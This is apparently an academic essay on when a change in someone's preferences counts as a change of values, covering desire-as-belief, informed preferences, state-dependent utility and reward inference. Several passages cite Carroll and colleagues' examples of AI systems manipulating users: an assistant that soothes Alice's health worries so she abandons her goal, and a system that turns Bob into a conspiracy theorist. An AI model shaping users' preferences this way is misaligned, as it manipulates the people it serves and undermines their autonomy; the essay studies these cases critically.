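Ordinary evidence can destroy this independence. Suppose a voter thinks that a bill has a 50 per cent chance of passing and, independently, a 60 per cent chance of being good. A well-informed friend then tells her that the bill won't both pass and be good, because its supporters would have to ruin it to get it through. Three possibilities remain: the bill passes and is bad (originally 20 per cent), fails and is good (30 per cent), or fails and is bad (20 per cent). Her belief that it is good is now 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, but her belief that it is good if it passes is 0. The desire-as-belief thesis implies that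 she wants it to pass to degree 0.43 and that her desire will fall to 0 as soon as it passes, which would violate invariance.

In this case, the thesis seems to be at fault. Once the voter has heard her friend, she should stop wanting the bill to pass, without waiting for the vote, because it will be bad if it passes. Her desire should follow C(Å | A), not C(Å). Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis split the thesis in 1996 into two claims, V(A) = C(Å | A) and independence, and blamed independence for the contradiction.

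Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replied that neither Humeans nor their opponents need the thesis Lewis refuted. He proposed instead that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. The two views differ because goodness comes in degrees. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that a walk would have a goodness of 1 and 50 per cent sure that a new medicine would have a goodness of 100, and that each would otherwise have none. On the desire-as-belief thesis, she would want the walk more. On Broome's proposal, she would want the medicine more, because its expected goodness is 50 and the walk's is 0.9.

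In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Lewis's invariance premise conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory he relied on. On a common reading of that theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and what someone already knows is no longer news. But they also refute, without using invariance, every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

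Bradley and List try to save the thesis by separating facts from values. They describe each possible world by its non-evaluative facts and the truth about what is good. If a person's beliefs about the two are independent, learning a fact does not change her beliefs about value, and a version of desire-as-belief is consistent with invariance. If her beliefs are not independent, Bradley and List see no reason to accept invariance. For example, a poor sprinter who is good at the high jump may hope that the true standard of athletic ability favours jumpers. If he learned that he was going to sprint well, he might hope that it favours sprinters.

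The distinction fits the married couple. The husband learned which description fitted his dinner, but his beliefs about which fully described meals are good stayed the same. His wife changed her beliefs about which of those meals are good, and her desires changed with them. She seems to have changed what she ultimately cares about, so hers was a value change as well as a change of belief. Someone could object that she always wanted to do whatever was right and has only found out what that is. That may be true of some people, but many who come to object to factory farming also come to care about the pigs.

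Hájek and Pettit offer another reply to Lewis, whose proofs assume that Å is the same proposition whatever the person believes and wants. If "good" means something like "good by my lights", Å can change as she changes, and the proofs fail. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since some proposition will always have a probability that matches her desire, and nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply is no worse for being easy, and that a number of theories in ethics already make goodness depend on the person in this way. But if the wife's standard of goodness changed as she did, we can no longer say that she only learned something about a fixed standard.

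Other replies question Lewis's framework. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Byrne and Hájek strengthened his result, then suggested that his opponents could escape it by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. They also suggested that the result applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express the opposing view. Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that versions of Lewis's argument return in all but one formulation of causal decision theory, and that the exception has its own problems.

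Bernard Williams discusses moral belief using a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave hates everything about military life, but his family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Williams grants that if Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would be motivated to enlist, because a man with that belief also has the matching feelings and dispositions to approve. But Williams doubts that Owen could reach the belief by deliberating correctly, since nothing Owen now cares about would lead him to it.

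One could use this to ask whether someone's new belief came from what they already cared about. If the argument that persuaded the wife started from her affection for dogs, she may only have worked out what an old concern required. But Williams thinks deliberation can add and remove motivations, so a concern she reached by reasoning from an old one may still be new.

### Informed preferences

False beliefs can distort what people want, so one might identify their values with what they would want if they knew the facts. Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences in roughly this way, as those the person would have with all the relevant information, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly calling the relevant facts to mind.

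This view gives the right answer about many ordinary mistakes. A waiter who knows that the fish is old doesn't help a customer by bringing him the sushi he ordered. But the view doesn't imply that informed people will want what is good for them. Bernard Williams considers someone who needs medicine but has no interest in preserving his health. Williams concludes that if this indifference doesn't rest on a false belief, and no deliberation from his other motives would remove it, the man's own motives give him no reason to take the medicine. A defender of informed preferences can accept this, because the aim was to find out what the man values, not to improve his values.

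Changes of desire that come from vividly imagining something are harder to classify. Williams observes that a man may want something to happen only because he has not imagined what it would be like, and may lose the desire once he does. But he adds that imagination can also create desires. A long film about sports cars may leave someone who was content with his bicycle longing for a car, even if he already knew every fact in it.

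Information can also destroy desires. A woman has agreed to give her brother a kidney. She then watches a film of the operation, with close-ups of the incision, and can't go through with it. She already knew that surgeons would cut her open, and the film has not changed her estimate of the risk. The film changed her mind, but it is hard to find anything in it that counts against her reasons for agreeing.

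Someone who trusts vivid information might answer that the donor had not really understood what she was agreeing to. People can know a fact in words and still give it too little weight, as the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study apparently did with labour pain. It helps to check whether the donor's new preference outlasts the images. The drinker still won't want petrol the next morning, however dull the warning was. If the donor is willing again within a week and still believes everything she believed after the film, the film probably acted on her more like a visceral factor than like new information. This evidence is not conclusive, because she may be willing again only because she has forgotten how the operation looked.

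The donor could also have watched a film of her brother on dialysis. If she watches both films, her decision may depend on which one she saw last, in which case there is no single answer to what she would want if she were vividly informed. A cautious defender could count a preference as her real one only if it would be the same whatever order she took in the facts. Her preference for not drinking petrol would easily pass this test, but she might have no settled preference about the kidney.

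## Tests for a genuine change of value

If the kidney donor is willing again within a week, most people would say that her values never changed, because her reluctance passed. They would give different reasons in other cases. The drinker's new preference about his glass followed from a new belief. A heroin user may wish that he didn't want the drug, and the eater accepted at eight that he wouldn't want eggs at nine. Each reason suggests a general test for a change of value, but each test has trouble with some case.

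### Depth

On one view, a person's values change only if a fundamental preference changes. The petrol case is then not a change of value, because only a derived preference changed. Hunger and craving are harder to classify, because it is unclear which preferences are fundamental. Dietrich and List propose that even a preference over fully specified outcomes rests on something more basic.

In their model, options have properties, such as being sweet or being vegetarian, and a person forms preferences by focusing on some of these properties and ignoring the rest. The properties that count at a given moment are "motivationally salient", and the set of them, M, is the person's motivational state. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. M can change from one situation to the next, while the weighing relation stays fixed. The person likes x at least as much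 as y in state M exactly when

{properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Suppose the weighing relation ranks the combination of sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither.

| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Both, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither |
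| Sweet | The two sweet cakes, then the other two |
| Healthy | The two healthy cakes, then the other two |
| None | All four equal |

Someone who thinks only about sweetness will choose a sweet, unhealthy cake over a healthy one that isn't sweet. If health becomes salient too, the choice reverses, although the weighing relation stays the same. In another example, a person used to care whether food tasted rich but, after suffering from gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy.

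Dietrich and List don't discuss hunger, but in their model, a loss of salience wouldn't by itself explain why someone who has eaten refuses eggs. Suppose that relieving hunger is a salient property at eight but not at nine. One of the model's axioms is that people are indifferent between options with the same salient properties, so this change would only make the eater indifferent to eggs. For him to refuse them, something else, such as heaviness on a full stomach, has to become salient and count against them.

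Even with that addition, the account oddly implies that the eater doesn't care at nine whether he'll have any lunch to relieve his hunger at one, because relieving hunger doesn't matter to him at nine. But people pack sandwiches straight after breakfast. A more natural view is that relieving hunger matters to him all morning, but a plate of eggs at nine would no longer relieve any. In that case, the properties of the eggs have changed and his motivational state has not. A shift in salience better explains why people who have just eaten sometimes buy too little food for later.

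The model suits craving better. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine would become salient inside and reverse his preference. Suppose the relevant properties are sobriety and the pleasure of drinking. Outside, only sobriety is salient, so he prefers not to drink. Inside, he might drink because only the pleasure is salient, even though his weighing relation ranks sobriety higher. Or both properties might be salient, and he drinks because his weighing relation ranks the pleasure higher.

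These explanations differ on what he cares about most. If the two properties are never salient to him together, we can't tell from his preferences which explanation is right, because Dietrich and List's weighing relation is unique only for combinations that the person compares in some motivational state.

An economist might try to keep the man's fundamental preferences fixed by treating his temptation as new information. Dietrich and List think this fails in general. Someone who learns by Bayes's rule keeps ruling out possibilities, so many preference changes caused by learning should be irreversible, whereas temptation comes and goes with the situation. A person with stable preferences over whole sequences of events would also not need to avoid the bar. Appetite is hard to explain as learning for the same reason as temptation, because it comes and goes every day. The economist could treat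 eggs at eight and eggs at nine on every date as separate options, but the person would then need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of options, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible.

If values are whatever stays fixed in their model, some large changes no longer count as changes of value. One of their examples is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Both players' weighing relations rank outcomes by adding up the salient payoffs. For a selfish player, only his own payoff is salient, so he does better to defect whatever the other player does. A player who cares about both people does better to cooperate whatever the other player does. Cooperating is worth 4 to her rather than 3 if the other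 player cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other player defects.

The two players have the same weighing relation. A miser could therefore become generous while keeping the same weighing relation, and anyone who identified his values with that relation would have to say that his values had not changed. The woman who stopped eating pork after hearing a moral argument raises the same problem, since the argument may have made the pigs' suffering salient to her for the first time.

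One could reply that a person's values are the preferences they have in a given motivational state. On this view, the miser's values have changed, but so have those of the man who walks into the bar. Dietrich and List also offer a second reading of their model, in which a person has stable preferences among options as he perceives them, and only his perception changes. They think the choice between the readings is partly a matter of interpretation and that psychology may ultimately have to settle it. Until it does, the depth test gives a clear answer in the petrol case but not in the miser's.

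### Duration

The donor's case suggests that a change of value has to last. Carroll and colleagues mention the argument that changes due only to momentary visceral factors or satiation are not "true reward change", and connect it to the older dispute about whether transient factors can change tastes. By this test, neither losing one's appetite after breakfast nor a craving that passes in an hour is a change of value. But lasting can't be sufficient, because the drinker will refuse that glass of petrol for the rest of his life even though his values haven't changed.

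A genuine change of value probably doesn't even have to last. A man hears a preacher on Monday, for example, and comes to care about God more than anything else. He gives half his savings to the church, asks his brother to forgive him and means every word of his prayers. By the following Monday his faith is gone. It is hard to see what more he could have done that week to show that he cared, even if his friends say his faith was never real.

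If a bus had killed him on the Wednesday, he would have kept his faith until he died. If duration is the test of a genuine change, whether his values had changed by Wednesday depends on what happened afterwards, which seems wrong.

A defender of the test could answer that the man's faith was already fragile on Wednesday, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. This works if his faith depended on something like the excitement of the crowd. It is less convincing if he lost his faith because a stranger on a train happened to give him a good argument against it, since many people keep their convictions for life only because they never happen to hear such an argument.

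Lifelong pain causes the opposite problem. A woman who loves dancing injures her back at 20 and is in pain until she dies at 80. For those sixty years she prefers sitting to dancing, but she would dance if the pain stopped for one evening.

Her case suggests testing whether a preference would survive the end of the bodily state that caused it, however long that state lasts. Her preference for sitting would not survive. A vegetarian's refusal of meat would persist whether he was hungry or full, so it would count as one of his values. This test is better than duration, and it explains why people treat a headache and a lifetime of pain alike.

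However, values may also depend on the body. Suppose that a mother will love her child only as long as her body produces a certain hormone, which it will do for the rest of her life. She may still have come to value the child. She differs from the dancer in her attitude to the cause. The dancer would gladly be rid of her pain, but the mother would be horrified at the thought of losing the hormone.

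### Endorsement

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described attitudes of this kind as second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict lacks free will when he takes the drug, because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by.

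A new preference does not necessarily belong to someone's values just because they want to have it. The eater is content not to want eggs at nine, and would be unhappy to find himself still ravenous, but his loss of appetite hardly counts as a new value.

A better test is whether the person's second-order preferences have changed. At both eight and nine, the eater wants to have an appetite when he needs food and not otherwise. The unwilling addict still wishes to be free of his craving while it lasts. Both before and after he smells the petrol, the drinker wants to be attracted to the glass only if it holds gin. By this test, none of them has changed his values. The woman who gave up pork probably has, because she now wants to be someone who is disturbed by the suffering of pigs, and she didn't before.

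In *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, David George (1998) used second-order preferences, or metapreferences, to explain when people have good reason to restrict their own future choices. Other economists had described such a person as two selves, an earlier one who restricts the later one's choices. George argued that this model gives a reason to side with the earlier self only if the later one's ability to act rationally is clearly impaired, and otherwise gives no reason to side with either. Metapreferences avoid this problem because a person can have a preference and at the same time prefer not to have it.

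George also held that a person who rules out a future choice is better off if doing so changes their preferences in a way they prefer. Suppose a smoker would most like to be free of the desire to smoke. Failing that, he would rather want cigarettes and have them than want them and go without. Throwing his cigarettes away at first leaves him wanting them and going without, which he ranks last. It makes him better off only if the desire fades, and he can judge this by a standard he held all along.

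The endorsement test doesn't fit some people. A two-year-old who comes to love her new brother has presumably formed no view about which desires she should have, but she now cares about someone she didn't care about before. A defender could restrict the test to people who reflect on their desires, but even their second-order preferences can change very briefly. A man who is ashamed of his temper may get drunk, spend an evening delighted to be the sort of man who fights, and be ashamed again by morning. Anyone who wanted to deny that his values changed for the evening would have to bring back something like the duration test.

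Outside influence can also change second-order preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction and has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits. She ends up eating unhealthily without guilt and approves of the assistant's influence, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

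A test of whether Alice's values changed can still work here, since her view of what she should want has plainly changed. But this is a problem for anyone who uses her approval to decide whether the change was good. They could consult her third-order preference about which second-order preferences to have, but that could change too. Frankfurt thought a person could end this series non-arbitrarily by identifying decisively with one of their desires. But Alice may now identify decisively with her love of fast food, and the assistant may have caused that as well.

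George (2001), in *Unpreferred Preferences*, argued that markets too seldom change people's preferences for the better, and too often change them for the worse, because nobody has recognised property rights in a person's preferences. People judge for themselves which changes are better or worse. In *Preference Pollution*, he discussed examples such as gambling and credit. A gambler who hates his habit has a complaint on George's account. If years of advertising also made him glad to be a gambler, he would no longer complain, though he would have just as much money at risk.

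Relying on a person's earliest second-order preferences, before anyone interfered with them, would protect Alice and the gambler, but it would not help someone who was raised to despise kindness, wanted at 18 to become more ruthless, and was grateful at 40 that he had failed.

### Agreement on conditional preferences

The eater has the same conditional preference at eight and at nine, to have a meal only if he is hungry. The values used earlier for a plate of eggs give the same numbers in both states.

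| | Eggs when hungry | Eggs when full |
|---|---|---|
| As he judges at eight, hungry | 10 | −5 |
| As he judges at nine, full | 10 | −5 |

One possible test is to compare what a person in each of two states would recommend for every circumstance, including those of the other state. If the recommendations always agree, the person has one set of conditional preferences, and only the circumstances have changed.

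The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished three kinds of preference. A now-for-now preference is what a person wants now for the present, a now-for-then preference is what they want now for a later time, and a then-for-then preference is what they will want then for that time. At eight, the eater's now-for-then preference is for no eggs at nine, and at nine his then-for-then preference is the same.

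Hare also thought that people should have an overriding preference now for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible. Someone who met this requirement would want his future self to get what that self will want, even if that self believed in conspiracies. His two states could then agree even after a drastic change of values. To avoid this result, the test has to set aside preferences held only out of deference to a later self. The eater's preference isn't of that kind. He wants no eggs at nine because they would do nothing for him when he is full.

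Disagreement between now-for-then and then-for-then preferences can also mislead. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes someone who wants apples now and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes he will want apples again. The two preferences differ only because he predicts his own tastes badly. Armstrong considers this a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period instead of at one moment. He adds that, in theory, a person could also have, at a single moment, a higher-level preference for being able to follow different tastes at different times. Projection bias is the same sort of mistake, and it may have led some employees in Amsterdam to order chocolate for a time when they would be full.

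A disagreement between a person's earlier and later preferences should count as a change of value only if it would remain after her factual mistakes were corrected. Suppose a woman foresaw how bad labour pain would be and still wanted her doctors to refuse her an anaesthetic. If she then asked for one in labour, she would really disagree with her earlier self. This test relies on informed preferences, which have difficulties of their own.

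New beliefs are easier to classify. Smelling the glass didn't change the drinker's conditional preferences. He wanted to drink it if it held gin and leave it if it held petrol, and he still does. Similarly, the man who gave up pork would always have refused it on the assumption that the pigs suffered so much. His wife used to accept it even on that assumption and now doesn't, so her conditional preferences have changed.

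In both states, however, she accepts that she should avoid pork if eating it is wrong. Many people would accept "if it is wrong, don't do it" no matter how much their moral views changed, so the test can distinguish the wife from her husband only if its conditions are non-evaluative facts.

Conditions that mention a person's own desires raise a similar problem. A woman of 20 might say that if she ever comes to care more about having children than about her career, she should have children. At 35 she does care more about having children, and she still agrees with her earlier statement. She has held the same rule for fifteen years, although by most people's standards her values have changed a good deal.

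We can answer this counterexample by replacing the desire in the rule with something an observer could check without asking what the person wants. The eater would accept at eight o'clock that nobody should serve him eggs within an hour of a large breakfast. The woman of 20 probably wouldn't accept that she should have children at 35 whatever she wants by then. A young man attached to his money probably wouldn't agree that he should give it away after ten years in a monastery. Broome's point that a cause of preference need not be an object of preference explains why the replacement helps. Breakfast causes the eater's later preference, and he also has a view in advance about what should follow it. The monastery would make the young man generous, but beforehand he doesn't want it to.

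The answer is incomplete because people can also accept such rules out of deference. Someone may agree that her family should move her somewhere quieter when she is 80, because she expects to prefer comfort by then. This could be an ordinary conditional preference about life with a weak heart, or it could be a concession to her older self, whose tastes she doesn't share. The rule is the same either way, so one would have to ask why she accepts it to tell which it is.

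Craving also covers different cases. Charlie T went looking for heroin against his own judgement, and he agreed with his sober self about what should happen. During withdrawal, another user might sincerely think he should have heroin and then, once sober, just as sincerely think he should not have had it. If he isn't wrong about the facts in either state, his two judgements conflict about the same situation. Being hungry before breakfast and full afterwards never produces that conflict.

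Carroll and colleagues give a clearer example of such a disagreement. Diana is tired and on the sofa, scrolling through bad news. At each step, an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or lets her become tired again. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

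| | Trainer nudges her | Trainer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As Diana judges when tired | −100 | 10 |
| As Diana judges when energised | 100 | −100 |

Each row applies regardless of Diana's state when the trainer acts. The energised Diana gives 100 to being nudged on the sofa, while the tired Diana gives it −100. If she merely wanted to be nudged when energised and left alone when tired, she would be like the eater, and a trainer could satisfy her in both states by following one rule.

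Carroll and colleagues call a model "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have. Diana's case is ambiguous because never nudging her is best by her tired reward function and always nudging her is best by her energised one. The eater's case is not ambiguous as long as hunger is part of the state s, because serving him when he is hungry and leaving him alone when he is full is best by both his standards. Reward functions don't have to agree completely for a case to be unambiguous, since two of them could assign quite different numbers to a meal and still have the same best policy.

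They admit it isn't obvious whether Diana undergoes a "true preference change". Tiredness is a bodily state, and her refusal may be just a craving for rest. Her two judgements disagree, so someone has to choose between them, which nobody has to do for the eater. But this disagreement doesn't show that both judgements express her values.

### Two cases with the same mathematical form

An AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At each step it either shows him conspiracy material or does nothing, in which case he returns to his natural, uninfluenced state. In that state he never wants to see the material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one.

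In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's case is mathematically identical to Diana's. Both cases have one external state, two cognitive states, two actions and the same four reward values, and the actions move both people between their cognitive states in the same way. Only the labels differ: "tired" becomes "natural", "energised" becomes "influenced" and "nudge" becomes "show conspiracies".

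Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, because they think her energised state better represents her "higher self", but would want the system to leave Bob alone. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so no rule that uses only that structure can recommend both. Over three steps, a rule that adds up the person's ratings at each step gives repeated nudging −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. It therefore favours both nudging Diana and turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A rule that rates all three steps by the person's initial cognitive state gives nudging −300 and doing nothing 30, so it leaves both of them alone.

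Carroll and colleagues imagine a single environment that starts at random as either Diana's case or Bob's. They argue that if the right answers are to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, every utility function U(ξ) over trajectories gets at least one of them wrong.

They assume those answers only for the sake of argument. They note that nudging Diana could be paternalistic and that she may be right to want some peace. In their own table of verdicts, they mark influencing Bob as undesirable, nudging Diana as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. Someone who agreed with that table could leave both people alone without making a mistake in either case.

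The same argument can be made with a depressed man who turns down treatment. Once he is better, he is glad his doctor kept encouraging him, and he wants the doctor to do the same if he relapses and refuses again. A modeller could give him the same four numbers and the same transitions as Diana. Even people who would leave Diana on her sofa may think the doctor should keep encouraging him.

Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs and Diana's don't, but the models leave out this difference. If the models recorded beliefs separately, the two cases would no longer have the same form, and a test of informed preferences might distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model is flawed if it omits anything relevant. They reply that including everything relevant would be extremely hard in practice, especially if people have to express it through rewards. They add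 that two cases could share the same numbers even if the numbers were each person's "true" reward function, particularly if nobody assumes that ratings are comparable between people or between one person's different states.

The tests in this section don't help if we apply them using only the model. Each new state lasts as long as the system keeps acting and ends one step after it stops, so duration can't distinguish Diana from Bob. Each person's two states disagree, so both cases fail the test of conditional agreement. The tests of depth and endorsement can't be applied, because the model doesn't record whether a rating rests on a belief or whether the person wants to have it.

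A formal test can therefore show that a person would choose differently in two states, but it can't establish which state's choice an assistant should follow. That depends on facts such as whether Bob's new belief is true, whether the system misled him, and whether Diana hired the trainer because she knew what she was like on the sofa. A modeller could add such facts, but would first have to judge that deception matters and tiredness doesn't, or the reverse.

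## Whether choices and feedback reveal which kind of change occurred

Even if everyone agreed on whether deception and tiredness matter, and therefore on what counts as a change of value, an observer who saw only people's choices might not be able to tell whether such a change had occurred.

A guest at a conference can buy a non-refundable ticket each morning for that evening's buffet, which is worth nothing to him unless he is hungry by then. On Monday he will pay up to £5. He might think he has a 50 per cent chance of being hungry and value the buffet at £10 if he is, or he might put the chance at 25 per cent and the value at £20. On Tuesday he will pay at most £2.50. Perhaps he has heard about a large afternoon tea and thinks he is half as likely to be hungry, or perhaps he likes the food half as much as before. The first would be a change of belief and the second a change of taste, but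 he would offer £2.50 either way.

### What bets can reveal

The observer could try to measure the guest's beliefs separately, using bets. Economists usually infer beliefs this way, partly because they want the beliefs that people are ready to act on. Suppose the guest is indifferent between a bet that pays £1 if he is hungry at seven and one that pays £1 if he isn't. If a pound is worth the same to him either way, he thinks the chances are equal, which would make Monday's buffet worth £10 to him. But if a pound is worth twice as much to him when he is hungry, because he can spend it on food, then he puts the chance of hunger at one in three, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

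Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015) explores it in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* through a case that Robert Aumann described in a letter to Leonard Savage. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. Suppose he thinks the chances are even. A prize of £x is worth x to him if she lives, but he would enjoy everything half as much without her, so it is worth x/2 if she dies. A bet that pays £100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet that pays £100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The decision theorist would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die.

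If nothing would matter to Mr Smith after his wife's death, he would have no use for money he won by betting on it, and his bets would suggest that he is certain she will live. In both versions, his choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions on preferences, so an observer could not tell from them that the inferred beliefs are wrong. Other reactions do show in his choices. If losing her would make him cautious about money, so that £x was worth √x to him instead of x, he would rather bet on her survival when the prize is £100 but on her death when it is 25p. No single belief about the operation could explain both bets.

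The general result takes only a few lines. Let π(s) be the probability that someone gives to state s, and u_s(x) the worth of outcome x in that state. Choose any positive number a(s) for each state, and let A be the sum of π(s)a(s) over all the states. Then replace the probabilities and utilities with

σ(s) = π(s)a(s)/A and w_s(x) = u_s(x)/a(s).

In every state, their product is

σ(s)w_s(x) = π(s)u_s(x)/A.

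A is the same for every option, so dividing by it never changes which option has the highest total. The new probabilities and utilities therefore predict the same choices as the old ones. The economist Edi Karni has often pointed this out, and Baccelli also cites a 1990 discussion by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion about beliefs is that someone who cares what they would win in a given event must think it has some chance of happening.

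This doesn't matter to a caterer who only wants to know how many tickets to expect, but it matters to someone who has to decide for the guest, for example whether to buy him a ticket on a day when he is certain to be hungry. That ticket would be worth £10 to him on one account and £20 on the other.

Questions about imaginary cases can help separate a person's beliefs from his values. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) combines people's actual preferences with their preferences under hypothetical probabilities. The decision theorist could ask Mr Smith to suppose that his wife is equally likely to live or die, and to name the prize, paid if she lives, that would be worth as much to him as £100 paid if she dies. If he says £50, money is worth half as much to him without her, and the theorist can then infer his beliefs from his real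 bets.

However, Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that the 1983 method depends on an arbitrary hypothetical probability and doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They show that an earlier system of Karni and Schmeidler's does guarantee one. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. For instance, Mr Smith can say what he would prefer at imaginary odds, but he can't actually bet at those odds.

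### Two explanations of one reversal

After a large dinner on Sunday, a woman orders a salad for Monday's lunch. On Monday she is hungry and asks for a burger. Economists have two standard explanations for this, and Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, point out that they lead to different conclusions about which meal a helper should bring. One explanation is present bias, meaning that she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure. In that case, asking for the burger is the mistake, and the helper should bring the salad. The other is that her preferences depend on her state and she failed to foresee her hunger. Then the mistake was ordering the salad, and the helper should bring the burger.

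An outsider usually can't tell which explanation is right. Present bias depends on the passage of time and the alternative on a change of state. These are easy to distinguish in theory, but a person's state can't change without time passing. Krügel and Uhl warn that this makes almost any paternalistic intervention justifiable. A health campaigner can call the burger a temptation and claim to be serving the woman's true preference, and a burger chain can claim the same by calling the salad a failure of foresight.

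Economic theorists have to make the same choice. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) includes a model of someone whose preferences may shift after he learns about his options but before he chooses. His original utility function seems the better measure of his welfare if temptation caused the shift, and his changed one if he fell ill or became a parent. The equations represent only the shift, so the modeller must already know its cause to choose between the two functions.

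An advance choice can reflect either a misprediction or a disagreement with one's later self. Krügel and Uhl object that experiments on hunger and craving have not separated the two. In Read and van Leeuwen's study of snacks in Amsterdam, the experimenters pretended to have lost the list of orders so that people could choose again. They never offered to make the first order binding. Such an offer might have appealed to someone who wanted to hold himself to fruit, but not to someone who hadn't foreseen his hunger.

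A 2008 experiment by Michael Sayette and colleagues raises the same doubt. Smokers named the smallest payment they would accept to put off smoking for another five minutes at a later session, after at least 12 hours without nicotine. Some named it while already deprived and others after smoking as usual. At the later session, everyone had an unexpected chance to name a new amount, and those who had smoked as usual before the first session revised theirs more.

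Sayette and colleagues concluded that these smokers had underestimated how much they would value a cigarette. Yet their predictions of how strong their urge would be were not significantly worse than those of the deprived smokers. Krügel and Uhl suggest that these smokers foresaw the urge and disapproved of it. They may be right, but a smoker could also correctly predict a strong urge and still misjudge how much money it would take to make him wait.

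Purchases outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. The colder it is when people order winter clothes from a catalogue, the more likely they are to send them back. The usual explanation is that people feeling the cold overestimate how much they will want a coat. Krügel and Uhl reply that someone who had made this mistake several times could repeat it unknowingly only by forgetting it each time.

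Krügel and Uhl recall a story the economist Thomas Schelling told about himself. As a boy he saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen himself by removing a blanket from his bed. He woke in the night too cold to look for it and swore to put it back the next day, but at bedtime he was warm and left it off again. Krügel and Uhl see the warm boy and the cold boy as two selves in conflict. But memory doesn't always prevent misprediction, as the women who had given birth before found in labour. The warm boy could have remembered being cold without being able to imagine how cold.

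In a separate experiment on getting up early, Krügel and Uhl found that people valued morning sleep differently when rested and unrested, and that the passage of time could not explain the difference. They acknowledge that others need to run such tests on other decisions. Meanwhile, they recommend giving up the idea of a true preference and leaving people to manage their own conflicting preferences. This advice is harder to follow for the person fetching Monday's lunch than for economists, because that person has to choose one of the dishes.

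### Mistakes that look like values

Engineers who estimate a reward function from someone's choices face similar problems. They usually rely on the Boltzmann rule, used earlier for the eater's eggs. Its general form is

P(a) = exp(αR(a)) / Σ_b exp(αR(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options b, and α measures how consistently the person picks better ones. If α is 0, they choose at random, and the larger it is, the closer they come to always choosing the best. With α at 1, someone for whom soup is worth 2, salad 1 and a burger 0 will choose soup about 67 per cent of the time, salad 24 per cent and the burger 9 per cent. Halving α and doubling the rewards gives the same percentages, so choices here again fix only a product.

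This formula allows for random slips, which average out over many choices, but not for influences that consistently push choices in one direction. Suppose a woman who orders her groceries online chooses crisps over fruit 90 per cent of the time when she is hungry and 30 per cent of the time when she is full. If she places 80 per cent of her orders before dinner, when she is hungry, and the rest after, she chooses crisps 78 per cent of the time overall. With α at 1, a method that ignores hunger puts crisps ahead of fruit by ln(78/22), or about 1.3. If she then starts ordering only after dinner, the estimate falls to ln(30/70), or about −0.8. She would seem to have come to prefer fruit, although she has changed only when she shops.

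Mistakes can enter the estimate in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their paper was an early attempt to infer people's mistakes along with their preferences. They imagined agents looking for a restaurant on a small grid. Each agent has utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, a level of consistency α, and possibly a tendency to discount delayed rewards. A reward delayed by d steps is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly the agent discounts. The method starts with a prior probability for each possible kind of agent and raises the probability of those likely to take the observed route.

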